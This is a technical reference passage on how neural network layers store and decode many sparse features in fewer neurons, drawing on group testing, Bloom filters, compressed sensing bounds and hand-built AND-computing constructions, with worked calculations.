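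2. Every neuron of a codeword in P also belongs to some codeword in N. Because the code is k-disjunct, covering a codeword of P takes at least k + 1 codewords from N.
3. Hu and Zhang prove a general inequality about coverings, which in this situation gives (k + 1)² ≤ b·Σ 1/Mₓ, where the sum runs over the neurons of the codeword in P.
4. Multiply this by the codeword's weight and add over all of P. Each neuron used contributes Mₓ/Mₓ = 1 on the right, so (k + 1)²·a ≤ b·n. Since a is at least b, n is at least (k + 1)².

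In the affine plane, P can be the rows and N the columns, all with weight 1. Then b = 3, each Mₓ is 1, and the inequality in step 3 becomes 9 ≤ 9.

With 50 neurons, the theorem allows k to be at most 6. If the all-on decoder must work for every set of seven active features, no code does better than giving each feature its own neuron.

### Every active set or almost every active set

The number of neurons also has to grow with the number of features. Aldridge and colleagues review the bounds for disjunct codes. When F is large and k grows more slowly than √F, a k-disjunct code needs at least a constant times k² log F / log k neurons. Some k-disjunct codes use only a constant times k² log F neurons, so the two bounds differ only by a factor of log k, ignoring constants.

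One of Kautz and Singleton's constructions gets close to these bounds by using the condition kλ < w directly. Each feature is a polynomial of degree at most 3 with coefficients from 0 to 36, evaluated modulo the prime 37. There are 37⁴ such polynomials, or about 1.87 million. The neurons are in 31 groups of 37, and in group t, a feature uses the neuron whose number is the value of its polynomial at t. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so λ = 3 while w = 31. Since 10 × 3 < 31, the all-on decoder with 1,147 neurons is exact for any ten active features out of the 1.87 million.

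A much smaller layer is enough if the decoder may fail on a few active sets. A layer of n on-or-off neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, and k features out of F can be active in (F choose k) ways, so identifying nearly all of these sets takes at least about log₂ (F choose k) neurons, which is roughly k log₂(F/k). For ten active features out of 1.87 million, the minimum is 187 neurons. Random codes need only a constant times k log F neurons to identify the active set with a small probability of error, so a guarantee for every set requires close to k times as many neurons.

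Aldridge and colleagues mention an interpretation, due to Gilbert and others, in which a guarantee for every set protects against an adversary who studies the code and then picks the active features that cause the most confusion. A neural network's inputs usually come from data, so the small-error bounds seem closer to its situation. But those bounds assume that all sets of k features are equally likely. If certain features often occur together and the code fails on those combinations, its error rate could be much higher than the bounds suggest.

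### The false-positive rate of a Bloom filter

The analysis of Bloom filters shows how long random codewords should be. Suppose each feature's codeword is formed by drawing w times at random, with replacement, from the n neurons, and k features are active.

The active features make kw picks in total. One pick misses a given neuron with probability 1 − 1/n, so the neuron stays off with probability

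(1 − 1/n)^(kw) ≈ e^(−kw/n).

An inactive feature causes a false alarm if all w of its neurons are on. Treating these neurons as independent, the probability is

ε ≈ (1 − e^(−kw/n))^w.

Longer codewords have two opposite effects. An inactive feature has more neurons that could reveal it, but the active features also switch on more neurons. To find the best length, let p = e^(−kw/n) be the fraction of neurons that stay off. Then w = −(n/k) ln p, and

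ln ε = −(n/k) · ln p · ln(1 − p).

The product ln p · ln(1 − p) doesn't change when p and 1 − p trade places, and it is largest at p = 1/2. The best code therefore leaves half the neurons off, with

w = (n/k) ln 2 and ε = 2^(−w).

Solving for n gives about 1.44·k·log₂(1/ε) neurons, or 9.6 per active feature for a false-positive rate of 1%. Rae and colleagues note that no method can use fewer than k·log₂(1/ε) bits when all sets are equally likely, so a Bloom filter uses about 44% more than the minimum.

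A decoder that checks all F features needs a small ε, because almost F inactive features could each cause a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms is about F·2^(−w), which falls below 1 once w exceeds log₂ F. For ten active features out of 1.87 million, with 400 neurons and codewords of 28 neurons, the expected number is 0.008. The decoder then identifies the whole active set on more than 99% of inputs, using about a third as many neurons as the polynomial code.

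### Why codewords should have equal lengths

A random code can also give every feature the same chance of using each neuron, with an independent coin flip for every entry of the code matrix. The number of neurons per feature then varies, which makes the all-on decoder less accurate. If half the neurons are on, an inactive feature with five neurons causes a false alarm with probability 1/32. If instead one feature has three neurons and another has seven, their probabilities are 1/8 and 1/128, and the average is about 1/15, roughly twice as high as 1/32.

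Aldridge and colleagues compare the two kinds of code at their best settings. With independent entries, let q be the probability that a feature uses a given neuron. The neuron reveals an inactive feature if it belongs to that feature's codeword and no active feature uses it, which has probability q(1 − q)^k. This is largest when q is about 1/k, where it equals about 1/(ek), with e ≈ 2.718. The false-positive rate with n neurons is then

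(1 − 1/(ek))ⁿ ≈ e^(−0.368 n/k).

With w random picks per feature, the Bloom filter formula gives 2^(−(n/k) ln 2), which equals e^(−0.480 n/k). The exponent is 30.6% larger.

They express the result as a rate, the number of bits needed to specify the active set divided by the number of tests. When k is tiny compared with F, the all-on decoder reaches 0.53 bits per test with independent entries and 0.69 with nearly constant codeword length. The lengths are only nearly constant because a feature may pick the same test twice. If k grows as F^α, both rates are multiplied by 1 − α. Nearly constant length therefore raises the rate by 30.6%, and the gain is the same for a better decoder that also uses the positive tests to confirm active features. With the best decoder, codes of nearly constant length reach the highest rate possible for any set of tests fixed in advance.

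### The regularity prediction

These results concern the columns of the code matrix. The argument for equal rows, meaning that every neuron serves the same number of features, comes from counting overlaps. A neuron that serves r features is shared by r(r − 1)/2 pairs of features, and the sum over all neurons is the total overlap of the code. For a fixed number of ones in the matrix, this total is smallest when the rows are equal, because r(r − 1)/2 grows faster than r.

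In some designs, equal loads follow from the way pairs of neurons occur. *Constructing Block Designs from Complete Graphs* (2026) gives the counting argument for designs in general, and it is simplest for a Steiner system, where every two neurons share exactly one codeword. Fix one neuron and look at the r codewords that use it. Each contains w − 1 other neurons, and together they include every other neuron exactly once, so

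r(w − 1) = n − 1.

This gives the same r for every neuron. In the affine plane of order 3, it reads 4 × 2 = 8.

The regularity prediction is that, for features that are equally common and equally important, codewords have nearly equal lengths, neurons carry nearly equal loads, and few pairs of features share more than one neuron. The case for equal lengths is the strongest because they come with a measured gain in efficiency. The case for equal loads is weaker because Aldridge and colleagues don't need them for their main results, although they say that codes with equal lengths and equal loads help in other settings. With 100 features, 50 neurons and five neurons per feature, equal loads of 10 give a total overlap of 2,250 across all pairs of features. Random codewords of the same length average 2,475, only 10% more.

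Random codes are also the right comparison for a trained network, because they are partly regular by chance. In a random code of this size, the loads have a standard deviation of about 3, so the 50 neurons might serve anywhere from 4 to 17 features each. About 355 of the 4,950 pairs of features share two or more neurons. A network is more regular than a random choice of equal-length codewords only if its loads vary clearly less than this, or if clearly fewer pairs of features share two or more neurons.

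The prediction may fail for features that differ in frequency or importance. A network could reasonably use more neurons for a feature whose errors are more harmful, which would make codeword lengths unequal without making the code worse.

### Codeword lengths for 100 features and 50 neurons

Design theory and the Bloom filter formula suggest quite different codeword lengths for a layer with 100 features and 50 neurons, the size of the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained. The figures below are this reference's own calculations.

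Suppose first that no two features may share more than one neuron. Then the codewords that use a given neuron have no other neuron in common. Each takes w − 1 of the remaining 49 neurons, so a neuron can serve at most 49/(w − 1) features, rounded down. Counting the ones in the matrix then limits the number of features to

F ≤ (50/w) × ⌊49/(w − 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is a case of the Johnson bound from coding theory. It allows 200 features at w = 4, 120 at w = 5 and only 75 at w = 6. A code for 100 features with overlap at most one can therefore use at most five neurons per feature.

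A Steiner system provides a five-neuron code, which the bound alone doesn't prove exists. Banakh, Hetman and Ravsky (2025), in *Steiner systems S(2,6,226) and S(2,6,441) exist*, recall that for codewords of up to five neurons, Steiner systems exist at every size that passes simple divisibility tests. A system with 45 neurons and w = 5 passes, which gives 45 × 44/(5 × 4) = 99 codewords, and the five remaining neurons form the hundredth.

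This code has uneven loads, because 45 neurons have eleven features each and the other five have one each. A different construction of the same size makes the loads equal. With the neurons numbered from 0 to 49 around a circle, shifting the codewords {0, 1, 4, 11, 38} and {0, 2, 8, 17, 22} by every number from 0 to 49 gives 100 codewords, with ten features on every neuron. The 20 distances between neurons within the two starting codewords, measured the shorter way around the circle, are all different and all below 25. Two codewords that shared two neurons would need the same distance to occur twice, so no two codewords share more than one neuron. With w = 5 and λ = 1, the all-on decoder is therefore exact for any four active features.

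At w = 6, the main uncertainty is whether a code can reach even 75 features. Removing one neuron and its ten codewords from a Steiner system with 51 neurons would give such a code, but Banakh and colleagues list the existence of a system of that size as undecided. A computer search had already ruled out a system with 46 neurons. Neither system could provide 100 features.

The Bloom filter formula gives w = (50/k) ln 2, which depends on how many features are active. The next table compares random codewords of the best length with the five-neuron code made by shifting. The entries for random codewords come from the false-positive formula, and the five-neuron entries are exact averages over all active sets.

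| Active features | Best random codeword length | False alarms per input, random codewords | False alarms per input, five-neuron code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

For two active features, the formula gives a length of about 17, more than three times the limit from the Johnson bound. The formula allows repeated picks, so 17 picks from 50 neurons give only 14 or 15 different ones, but that is still well above the limit. Random codewords need the extra length because nothing controls their overlaps. The five-neuron code makes fewer errors than random codewords in every row of the table, and about a tenth as many with five active features. With two active features the difference hardly matters, since random codewords of 17 neurons cause a false alarm on fewer than one input in a thousand.

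Short codewords have another advantage if the next layer must read the features' values. Subtracting 0.1 from every weight of the five-neuron code gives each feature a weight of 0.9 on its own neurons and −0.1 on the others, so each direction has a squared length of 4.5. Two features have an inner product of 0.5 if they share a neuron and −0.5 if they don't, so every pair has a cosine of exactly 1/9 or −1/9. The coherence of 1/9 equals that of the equiangular tight frame with 100 directions in 45 dimensions, and is close to the Welch bound of 0.10 for 50 dimensions. Random codewords of 17 different neurons, also shifted so that their weights sum to zero, have a typical cosine of 0.14, about the same as random directions.

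## Theorems on decoding from compressed sensing

The number of neurons a layer needs depends on how its features are decoded. Shi and colleagues observe that published bounds often seem to conflict only because they assume different decoders, inputs or permitted errors. If a linear readout must work on every input, the number of neurons has to grow roughly with the square of k, the number of active features. If the readout is allowed to fail on a few inputs, or if the decoder can solve an optimization problem, the number only has to grow in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

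### A linear readout for every input

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the assumption that h = Ax. Linear accessibility means that each feature can be recovered by its own fixed weighted sum of the neurons, ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ for feature i, where the readout vector bᵢ may differ from the direction aᵢ. They require an error below ε on every feature, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

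Low coherence is one way to meet this requirement, because overlaps below ε/k keep the total interference below ε. The packing formula for random directions shows that F such directions fit into about

n = 4k² ln F / ε²

neurons. For fixed k and ε, the number of features can still grow exponentially with n, but doubling k takes four times as many neurons.

No linear readout can do much better. For a fixed ε below 1/2, Garg and colleagues prove that n must be at least a constant times (k²/log k)·log(F/k), provided that F exceeds 5k³/ε². With 20 active features and ε = 1/2, F must exceed 160,000. Their proof uses the matrix M whose entries are the inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩.

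1. M has rank at most n, and its diagonal entries are within ε of 1.
2. Noga Alon showed in 2003 that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If n is too small, every group of about F/(4k) features therefore contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k.
3. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there must then be so many interfering pairs that some readout picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features.
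4. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features produces an error above ε.

This argument makes no assumption about how the directions are arranged, so it covers some strange cases. Let c₁, …, c_F, u and v be nearly orthogonal unit vectors, and let aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v. Any two feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each readout vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the feature it reads. The readout still works, because ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is close to 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise. This construction raises the estimated number of neurons by a factor of 256, and it is impossible if all the vectors must have lengths near 1. But it shows that large cosines between a network's feature directions don't prove that a linear readout would fail.

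Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the result for features that are either 0 or 1. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if its output is positive exactly when a feature is active, a threshold on the weighted sum already separates the active cases from the inactive ones. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for thresholds when k is below √F.

### Why most inputs need fewer neurons

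Interference is worst when it all has the same sign. On most inputs the signs differ and much of the interference cancels. Two random directions typically overlap by 1/√n, so k active features cause interference of about √(k/n) when the signs are mixed, compared with k/√n when they are all the same.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into an explicit bound. Fix a set of k active features with values of at most 1, and then draw the directions at random. The tied readout, which uses bᵢ = aᵢ, has an error below ε on every feature with probability at least 1 − δ if

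n ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2F/δ).

Averaging over all sets of k features shows that at least one code works for a fraction 1 − δ of those sets. So a linear readout that may fail on a few inputs needs a number of neurons proportional to k log F, rather than the k² log F needed to work on every input. Group testing has the same difference between codes that work for every active set and codes that work for almost every one.

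The bound is conservative. Vompa ran 40,000 random trials for each combination of up to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and 64 to 512 neurons. Where failures were rare, the observed failure rate closely matched a normal approximation to the interference, which never predicts more failures than the bound. The trials used random directions and chose the active features uniformly, and neither assumption has to hold in a language model.

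### What one ReLU step adds

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are 0 or 1 and a decoder that computes ReLU(⟨aᵢ, h⟩ + βᵢ) for each feature. Suppose that the directions have length one and that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. They choose the bias

βᵢ = −1/2 − p Σ_{j≠i} ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

which makes the input to the ReLU

(xᵢ − 1/2) + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩(xⱼ − p).

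The sum in the bias cancels the average interference and leaves only its fluctuations around zero. The constant −1/2 then centers active features at +1/2 and inactive ones at −1/2. If every fluctuation is smaller than 1/2, the ReLU returns a positive number for each active feature and exactly zero for each inactive one. Doubling the outputs brings the active ones close to 1.

For a tight frame of low coherence, the decoder identifies the whole active set with probability at least 1 − δ if the expected number of active features is at most about n/(8 ln(2F/δ)). Vompa's bound for a linear readout gives the same limit when ε = 1/2, so the ReLU does not increase the number of active features that can be identified. Here n can grow more slowly than k² because a few failures are allowed.

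The ReLU does greatly reduce the total error. For example, a million features might have random directions in 2,000 neurons, with ten of the features active at value 1. A tied linear readout then has an expected squared error of about k/n = 0.005 on each feature. This adds up to 5,000 over all the features, while the squares of the true values add up to 10. When the ReLU step succeeds, the inactive features have no error, and the ten active ones have a total squared error of about 0.2.

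If the ReLU step must work on every input, two kinds of input can defeat it. An inactive feature looks most active when the k features with the largest positive overlaps are on. An active feature looks least active when it appears with the k − 1 features whose overlaps are most negative. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature i,

(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of the k − 1 most negative overlaps) < ‖aᵢ‖².

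A computer can easily check this condition for any given code. For equiangular tight frames with more than n + 1 features, the largest guaranteed k is about half the reciprocal of the coherence, so it grows with √n. For codes with Gaussian random weights, the guaranteed k grows with √(n/log F). In an equiangular tight frame with 50 features and 25 neurons, all overlaps have absolute value 1/7, and the guarantee covers up to three active features. Some larger sets can still be decoded, and the input used to illustrate the method has six active features.

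For the five-neuron code with 100 features and 50 neurons, subtracting 0.1 from every weight gives overlaps of ±0.5 and squared lengths of 4.5. The condition is then 0.5(2k − 1) < 4.5, so one ReLU step identifies any four active features, the same limit as for the all-on decoder. For a Gaussian code of this size, the general guarantee does not cover even one active feature.

### Basis pursuit and the restricted isometry property

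Compressed sensing uses decoders that solve a new problem for each input. The most direct decoder would find the solution x of Ax = h with the fewest nonzero entries, but no known method does this efficiently for all codes. Basis pursuit instead picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_F|. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and its solutions tend to have many zeros.

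For example, equal amounts of the three colour directions at 120 degrees cancel, so if only feature 1 is active with value 1, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t) for every number t. Their absolute values add up to |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit finds the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the sum is smallest at t = −1. Basis pursuit then wrongly returns feature 3 with value −1. Allowing only nonnegative values rules out this answer and gives the correct one.

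A condition called the restricted isometry property guarantees success on every input. A code has this property for s features with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, any s feature directions behave almost as if they were orthogonal. Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that if this holds for 2k features with δ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41, basis pursuit recovers every x with at most k nonzero entries exactly.

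To see why, let x be the true list, T the set of its k active features, x′ the output of basis pursuit and d = x′ − x the error. Both lists produce h, so Ad = 0.

1. The absolute values in x′ add up to no more than those in x. Errors outside T can only increase this sum, so errors inside T must make up for them. The absolute values of d outside T therefore add up to at most those inside T.
2. Sort the entries of d outside T from largest to smallest and cut them into blocks of k. No entry is larger than the average of the block before it. Together with step 1, this implies that the lengths of all blocks after the first add up to at most the length of d on T.
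3. Let u be the part of d on T and the first block, which has at most 2k nonzero entries. Since Ad = 0, the later blocks must cancel Au. But the restricted isometry property keeps Au long, at ‖Au‖² ≥ (1 − δ)‖u‖², and it also makes the images of separate blocks nearly orthogonal, so the later blocks can cancel only a little. Working this out gives (1 − δ)‖u‖² ≤ √2·δ‖u‖².
4. When δ < √2 − 1, the number √2·δ is smaller than 1 − δ. The inequality then forces u to be zero, and by step 2 the rest of d is zero too.

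Random codes have the property when the number of neurons, n, is proportional to k log(F/k). For any one group of 2k directions, the probability that a random code distorts some length too much falls exponentially with n. There are roughly (F/k)^(2k) such groups, so n needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of this number, about 2k log(F/k), for the code to avoid distorting any group too much.

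Coherence alone guarantees decoding only for k up to about √n, because it bounds δ for 2k features by (2k − 1)μ and the Welch bound limits how small μ can be. But testing whether a particular large matrix has the restricted isometry property is computationally hard, so it is difficult to confirm that a trained network has it.

With exact arithmetic, 2k neurons would be enough for some decoder, because if every 2k directions are linearly independent, no two lists with k nonzero entries can give the same h. But tiny errors in h could then cause large errors in x. In 2010, Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff proved that a decoder whose error stays proportional to the small entries it ignores needs at least a constant times k log(F/k) measurements.

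### Sparse binary codes and fast decoding

A binary code with small overlaps permits a much simpler exact decoder. Suppose that each feature uses w neurons, that two features share at most λ of them, and that

2kλ < w.

If a feature is inactive, at most kλ of its neurons receive any input, so more than half of them have value zero. If it is active with value v, fewer than half receive any input from other features, so more than half have value exactly v. In both cases, the median of the feature's neurons equals its value. The polynomial code with 1,147 neurons has w = 31 and λ = 3, so taking medians recovers any five active features out of 1.87 million, whatever their values.

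This condition is twice as strict as kλ < w, which is enough for the all-on decoder, and it also makes the number of neurons grow with k². Expander codes avoid this growth by limiting the total number of collisions within a group of features, so a few pairs may overlap more. Radu Berinde, Anna Gilbert and others showed in 2008 that basis pursuit works on these sparse tables of zeros and ones. Random codes have the necessary expansion when each feature uses on the order of log(F/k) neurons, out of a total on the order of k log(F/k).

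They also permit fast iterative decoding if any s features, for s up to 2k, together reach more than three quarters of the ws neurons they would reach if they shared none. The decoder starts with an estimate of zero for every feature. At each step, it subtracts the contributions of its current estimates from the neurons' values. If more than half of a feature's neurons are left with the same nonzero number, it adds that number to the feature's estimate.

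1. Suppose that s estimates are wrong. Those features have ws connections and reach more than (3/4)ws neurons, so more than half of the ws connections must lead to a neuron that no other wrong feature uses.
2. At least one wrong feature therefore has more than half of its neurons to itself. All of these neurons show the size of its error, so the decoder can always make another correction.
3. Each correction sets more than half of a feature's neurons to zero and disturbs fewer than half, so the number of nonzero neurons always falls.
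4. At most wk neurons are nonzero at the start. If 2k estimates were ever wrong, step 1 would give more than wk nonzero neurons, which is impossible. The expansion condition therefore continues to apply until every estimate is right, after at most wk corrections.

A pass through all the features uses each of the F·w connections once, so it takes much less computation than solving a linear program. With noise, the numbers would no longer match exactly, so practical versions use medians.

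Equal codeword lengths matter in this proof because it tests every feature against the same threshold, a majority of w neurons. The proof does not require equal loads, although random biregular codes, which have equal loads, expand well. The theorem therefore supports the prediction of equal codeword lengths more strongly than the prediction of equal loads.

### The sudden failure of recovery

These guarantees give conditions under which recovery is certain, but basis pursuit often works with many more active features than they allow. As the number of active features k increases in a large random code, the probability of exact recovery stays close to 1 up to a threshold and then drops to almost 0. David Donoho and Jared Tanner calculated where this phase transition happens. With twice as many features as neurons, the limit is about 0.39n active features, or 0.56n if values cannot be negative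 and the decoder uses that constraint. For 100 features and 50 neurons, these limits are about 19 and 28, although the drop is more gradual in such a small layer.

The reason is geometric. Basis pursuit fails if A sends some change in x to zero and the change does not increase the sum of absolute values. Such changes form a cone in feature space, while the changes that A sends to zero form a random subspace with F − n dimensions. In a high-dimensional space, a random subspace almost certainly misses the cone if n is larger than a number that measures how wide the cone is, and almost certainly hits it if n is smaller. Amelunxen, Lotz, McCoy and Tropp proved this in 2014. For basis pursuit, the critical number of neurons is approximately the smallest value, over all t ≥ 0, of

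k(1 + t²) + (F − k)·E[max(|g| − t, 0)²],

where g is a standard normal random number and E denotes the average.

Elhage and colleagues also found abrupt changes in small networks. As features became rarer or more important, the networks switched between ignoring a feature, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. They called the resemblance to compressed sensing suspicious but did not establish a connection. Their transitions are changes in whether and how a network learns to store a single feature, whereas those in compressed sensing are changes in whether the whole list can be recovered from a fixed code.

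### Neurons needed for a million features

The table compares decoders for a million features. The linear and ReLU decoders only need to identify which features are active, where every active feature has value 1, while the other decoders recover arbitrary values exactly.

| Decoder and code | Inputs covered | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout with a threshold, or one ReLU step; random signs | all | 5,500 | 88,000 | more than a million |
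| One ReLU step; equiangular tight frame | all | 1,400 | 1,500 | 38,000 |
| Linear readout with a threshold, or one ReLU step; random directions | 99% | 770 | 3,100 | 15,300 |
| Basis pursuit; Gaussian weights | nearly all | 90 | 320 | 1,300 |
| Basis pursuit; Gaussian weights | all | C × 61 | C × 216 | C × 921 |
| Iterative decoder; expander code | all | C′ × 61 | C′ × 216 | C′ × 921 |
| Any decoder, with exact arithmetic | all | 10 | 40 | 200 |

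The theorems do not determine the constants C and C′ precisely. The numbers for equiangular frames are the minimum if a frame of the right size exists, which is often unknown. For five active features, that minimum follows from the bound F ≤ n(n + 1)/2. Where the entry is more than a million, sharing neurons has no advantage with that guarantee, because a million neurons would be enough to give every feature its own.

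The differences are just as large for a fixed layer. For 4,096 neurons (the width of one LLaMA model) and a million features, the formula for random signs guarantees recovery of any four active features. A linear readout with a threshold recovers 26 active features on 99% of inputs, and basis pursuit recovers about 370 on nearly all inputs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary n = k log(F/k) for several real model widths, leaving out the constant factor. For this layer, that boundary is at about 545 active features, roughly 50% more than the phase transition allows for a random code.

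### A capacity bound for trained networks

Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing to bound how many features their small networks could store. These networks consist of a linear code followed by a linear readout and a ReLU. If such a network recovers every allowed input with a small error, then keeping the k largest outputs and solving for their exact values would turn it into a compressed sensing decoder. If the code also has the restricted isometry property, the lower bound for such decoders applies, and n must be at least a constant times k log(F/k).

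This seems to allow exponentially many features. But in their networks each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so the number of active features is about pF and grows with F. Substituting k = pF gives

n ≥ c·F·p·log(1/p),

with an unknown constant c. For a given p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. The right-hand side also has an interpretation in information theory, since log(1/p) measures how surprising it is that a feature is active and pF is the expected number of such surprises. With natural logarithms, the limit on F is about 22n/c when p is 1% and 145n/c when p is 0.1%.

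The conclusion depends most on the assumption that p stays fixed as the number of features grows. A larger language model might add features that are much rarer than those it already has. If the i-th most common feature were active with a probability proportional to 1/i², the expected number of active features would stay below a constant however many features were added. The bound would then again allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. So the bound does not show that the number of features in a language model is limited to a fixed multiple of the number of neurons.

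The restricted isometry property is also a strong assumption for a trained code. The small networks often stored two features in opposite directions, which violates the property even when only those two features are active. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the networks also did not represent some features at all. Training minimized an average error, while the theorem requires accuracy on every allowed input.

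### Whether a network can afford a better decoder

Elhage and colleagues describe their networks as less powerful than compressed sensing algorithms because a single layer cannot run a long optimization. By this argument, the relevant rows of the table are those for linear and ReLU decoders, and storing features that only basis pursuit could recover would be of little use to a network.

The opposing argument is that a network has many layers, and several simple steps can do what a single one can't. Many algorithms for sparse optimization repeat an update such as

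x ← ReLU(x + Aᵀ(h − Ax)),

sometimes with a small step size and a negative bias. Consider the three colour directions again, with features 1 and 2 active at value 1. Starting from zero, one step gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), which identifies the active features but halves their values. The next steps give (3/4, 3/4, 0) and (7/8, 7/8, 0), so the error halves each time. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of current language models, can carry out a learned version of such an iteration. A language model could then store features more densely than a linear readout can handle.

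But this update keeps a separate estimate for every feature. With a million features, each step would need a million ReLUs, and a layer that large could give every feature its own neuron. Similarly, Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with m neurons can apply only m linear readouts. A network could still iterate on a small group of features that matter for its current computation.

Tests of iterative decoders on real activations gave mixed results. Vompa compared decoders that learn the feature directions from the activations, since nobody knows a trained network's code matrix in advance. For the vision model CLIP, a one-step decoder explained 70% of the variance, and one that refined its estimates 16 times explained 76%. For the language model Qwen3-4B, both explained 99.9%. Replacing the language model's activations with the one-step reconstruction raised its prediction loss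 by 0.10, and using the 16-step reconstruction raised it by 0.13. A different iterative method, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it, raised the loss by only 0.04. Vompa attributes this to the language model's few very large feature values, because subtracting them first makes the others easier to read. The better results show that some information is easier to extract in several steps, but they don't show that the models extract it that way.

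## Hand-built networks that compute with shared neurons

A useful network has to compute new features as well as keep stored ones readable. For example, "this text is in French and mentions a dog" is the AND of two stored features, and no weighted sum of the two equals it. A single ReLU neuron can compute it when the features are 0 or 1, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair this way would take about 5 × 10¹¹ neurons for a million features. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than the layer has neurons, and several researchers have shown that this is possible by designing weights by hand.

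### Reading ANDs without sharing the output neurons

The features themselves can be stored in few neurons. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many neurons are needed to store F features in random directions so that threshold units can read every pairwise AND. Each AND has its own output unit, which adds the readings of its two features. The sum is 0, 1 or 2, plus interference, and the unit activates if this total exceeds 1.5.

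The pairs most likely to cause errors have exactly one active feature. There are about kF of them, and their sums are only 0.5 below the threshold. The interference has a standard deviation of about √(2k/n), so the expected number of errors is roughly kF·e^(−n/16k). This number falls below 1 once n exceeds about 16k ln(kF).

This is more than a network needs if it only has to avoid errors on almost every input. On a rare input, one active feature may have an unusually high reading, which makes its ANDs with many inactive features wrong at once. Such inputs raise the average number of errors even when most inputs have none. If k is much smaller than F, avoiding errors on almost every input takes only about 8k ln F neurons. A threshold close to 2 reduces this to 2k ln F, because few pairs have both features active. For a million features with 100 active, the four formulas that combine these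 choices give between about 21,000 and 29,000 neurons.

But the half a trillion output units remain. To save neurons in the computation itself, the ANDs must share them.

### A layer that computes every AND

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues construct a single ReLU layer that contains the AND of every pair of features. They first assume that the layer receives each feature separately.

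1. Connect each neuron to each feature with probability p, using a weight of 1, and give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs the number of active features in its pool minus one, or zero if its pool has no active feature.
2. For features i and j, find the neurons whose pools contain both. There are about np² of them.
3. Average the outputs of these shared neurons. The average is the estimate of "i and j".

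Suppose k features are active. If i and j are both active, every shared neuron outputs at least 1, and the average output is about 1 + (k − 2)p, where the excess over 1 comes from other active features in the same pools. If only one of the two is active, a shared neuron outputs zero unless its pool contains another active feature, so the average is about (k − 1)p. If neither is active, a shared neuron responds only if its pool contains at least two other active features, and the average is about k²p²/2.

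The estimates are therefore accurate when p is much smaller than 1/k. But p cannot be too small, because every pair needs enough shared neurons for a reliable average. The construction depends on sparsity because if k doubles, p must halve to keep kp fixed, and the layer then needs four times as many neurons to give each pair the same number of shared neurons.

Hänni and colleagues choose p = (log F)²/√n and show that, for a fixed k, a width of order (log F)⁸/ε² keeps every estimate within ε of the correct value. For large F, this width grows far more slowly than the F²/2 neurons the simple design needs. Shi and colleagues caution that (log₂ F)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 1/4, the formula gives 4 × 10¹¹ neurons, almost one for each pair of features.

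The formula gives a much larger width than the construction needs. The largest error in the three cases is about kp, or k(log F)²/√n, so a width of order (log F)⁴ would be enough. A direct calculation for one size gives a tighter bound. Suppose there are a million features, at most five of them are active, p = 0.05, and the network reports an AND when the average exceeds 1/2. With 220,000 neurons, the expected number of mistakes over all pairs and all allowed inputs is below one, by a standard bound on random sums (the Chernoff bound), so some choice of connections makes no mistakes. Each feature uses about 11,000 neurons, and each pair shares about 550. If 1% of inputs may contain a mistake, 55,000 neurons are enough.

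Hänni and colleagues require estimates within ε because features that a threshold can barely separate are hard to compute with. They illustrate this with two features, "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive", and claim that no ReLU layer can make their AND separable by a threshold. That claim is false, because x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals the smaller of the two numbers, which is positive exactly when both are. Their concern is still justified, because this expression is close to zero on both sides of the boundary, and no continuous function can jump from 0 to 1 there.

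### Inputs that are already in superposition

In a deep network, the features that enter a layer may already share neurons. The layer can then estimate each feature with an inner product and connect the estimates to pools as before. Both steps are linear, so a single n × n matrix can do both.

Each neuron now collects interference from all pF features in its pool. A typical estimate has an error of √(k/n), and if the errors have random signs, they add up to about √(pF)·√(k/n). Since p is roughly 1/√n, this sum stays small only while F is well below n^(3/2). The layer therefore needs about F^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

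Hänni and colleagues give this width in their abstract, but in their theorem for superposed inputs they claim a smaller one, about √F. They also state a result for random weights that allows F to be any fixed power of n, which is better than both. They don't reconcile the three widths, but the calculation above supports F^(2/3) for the design with pools.

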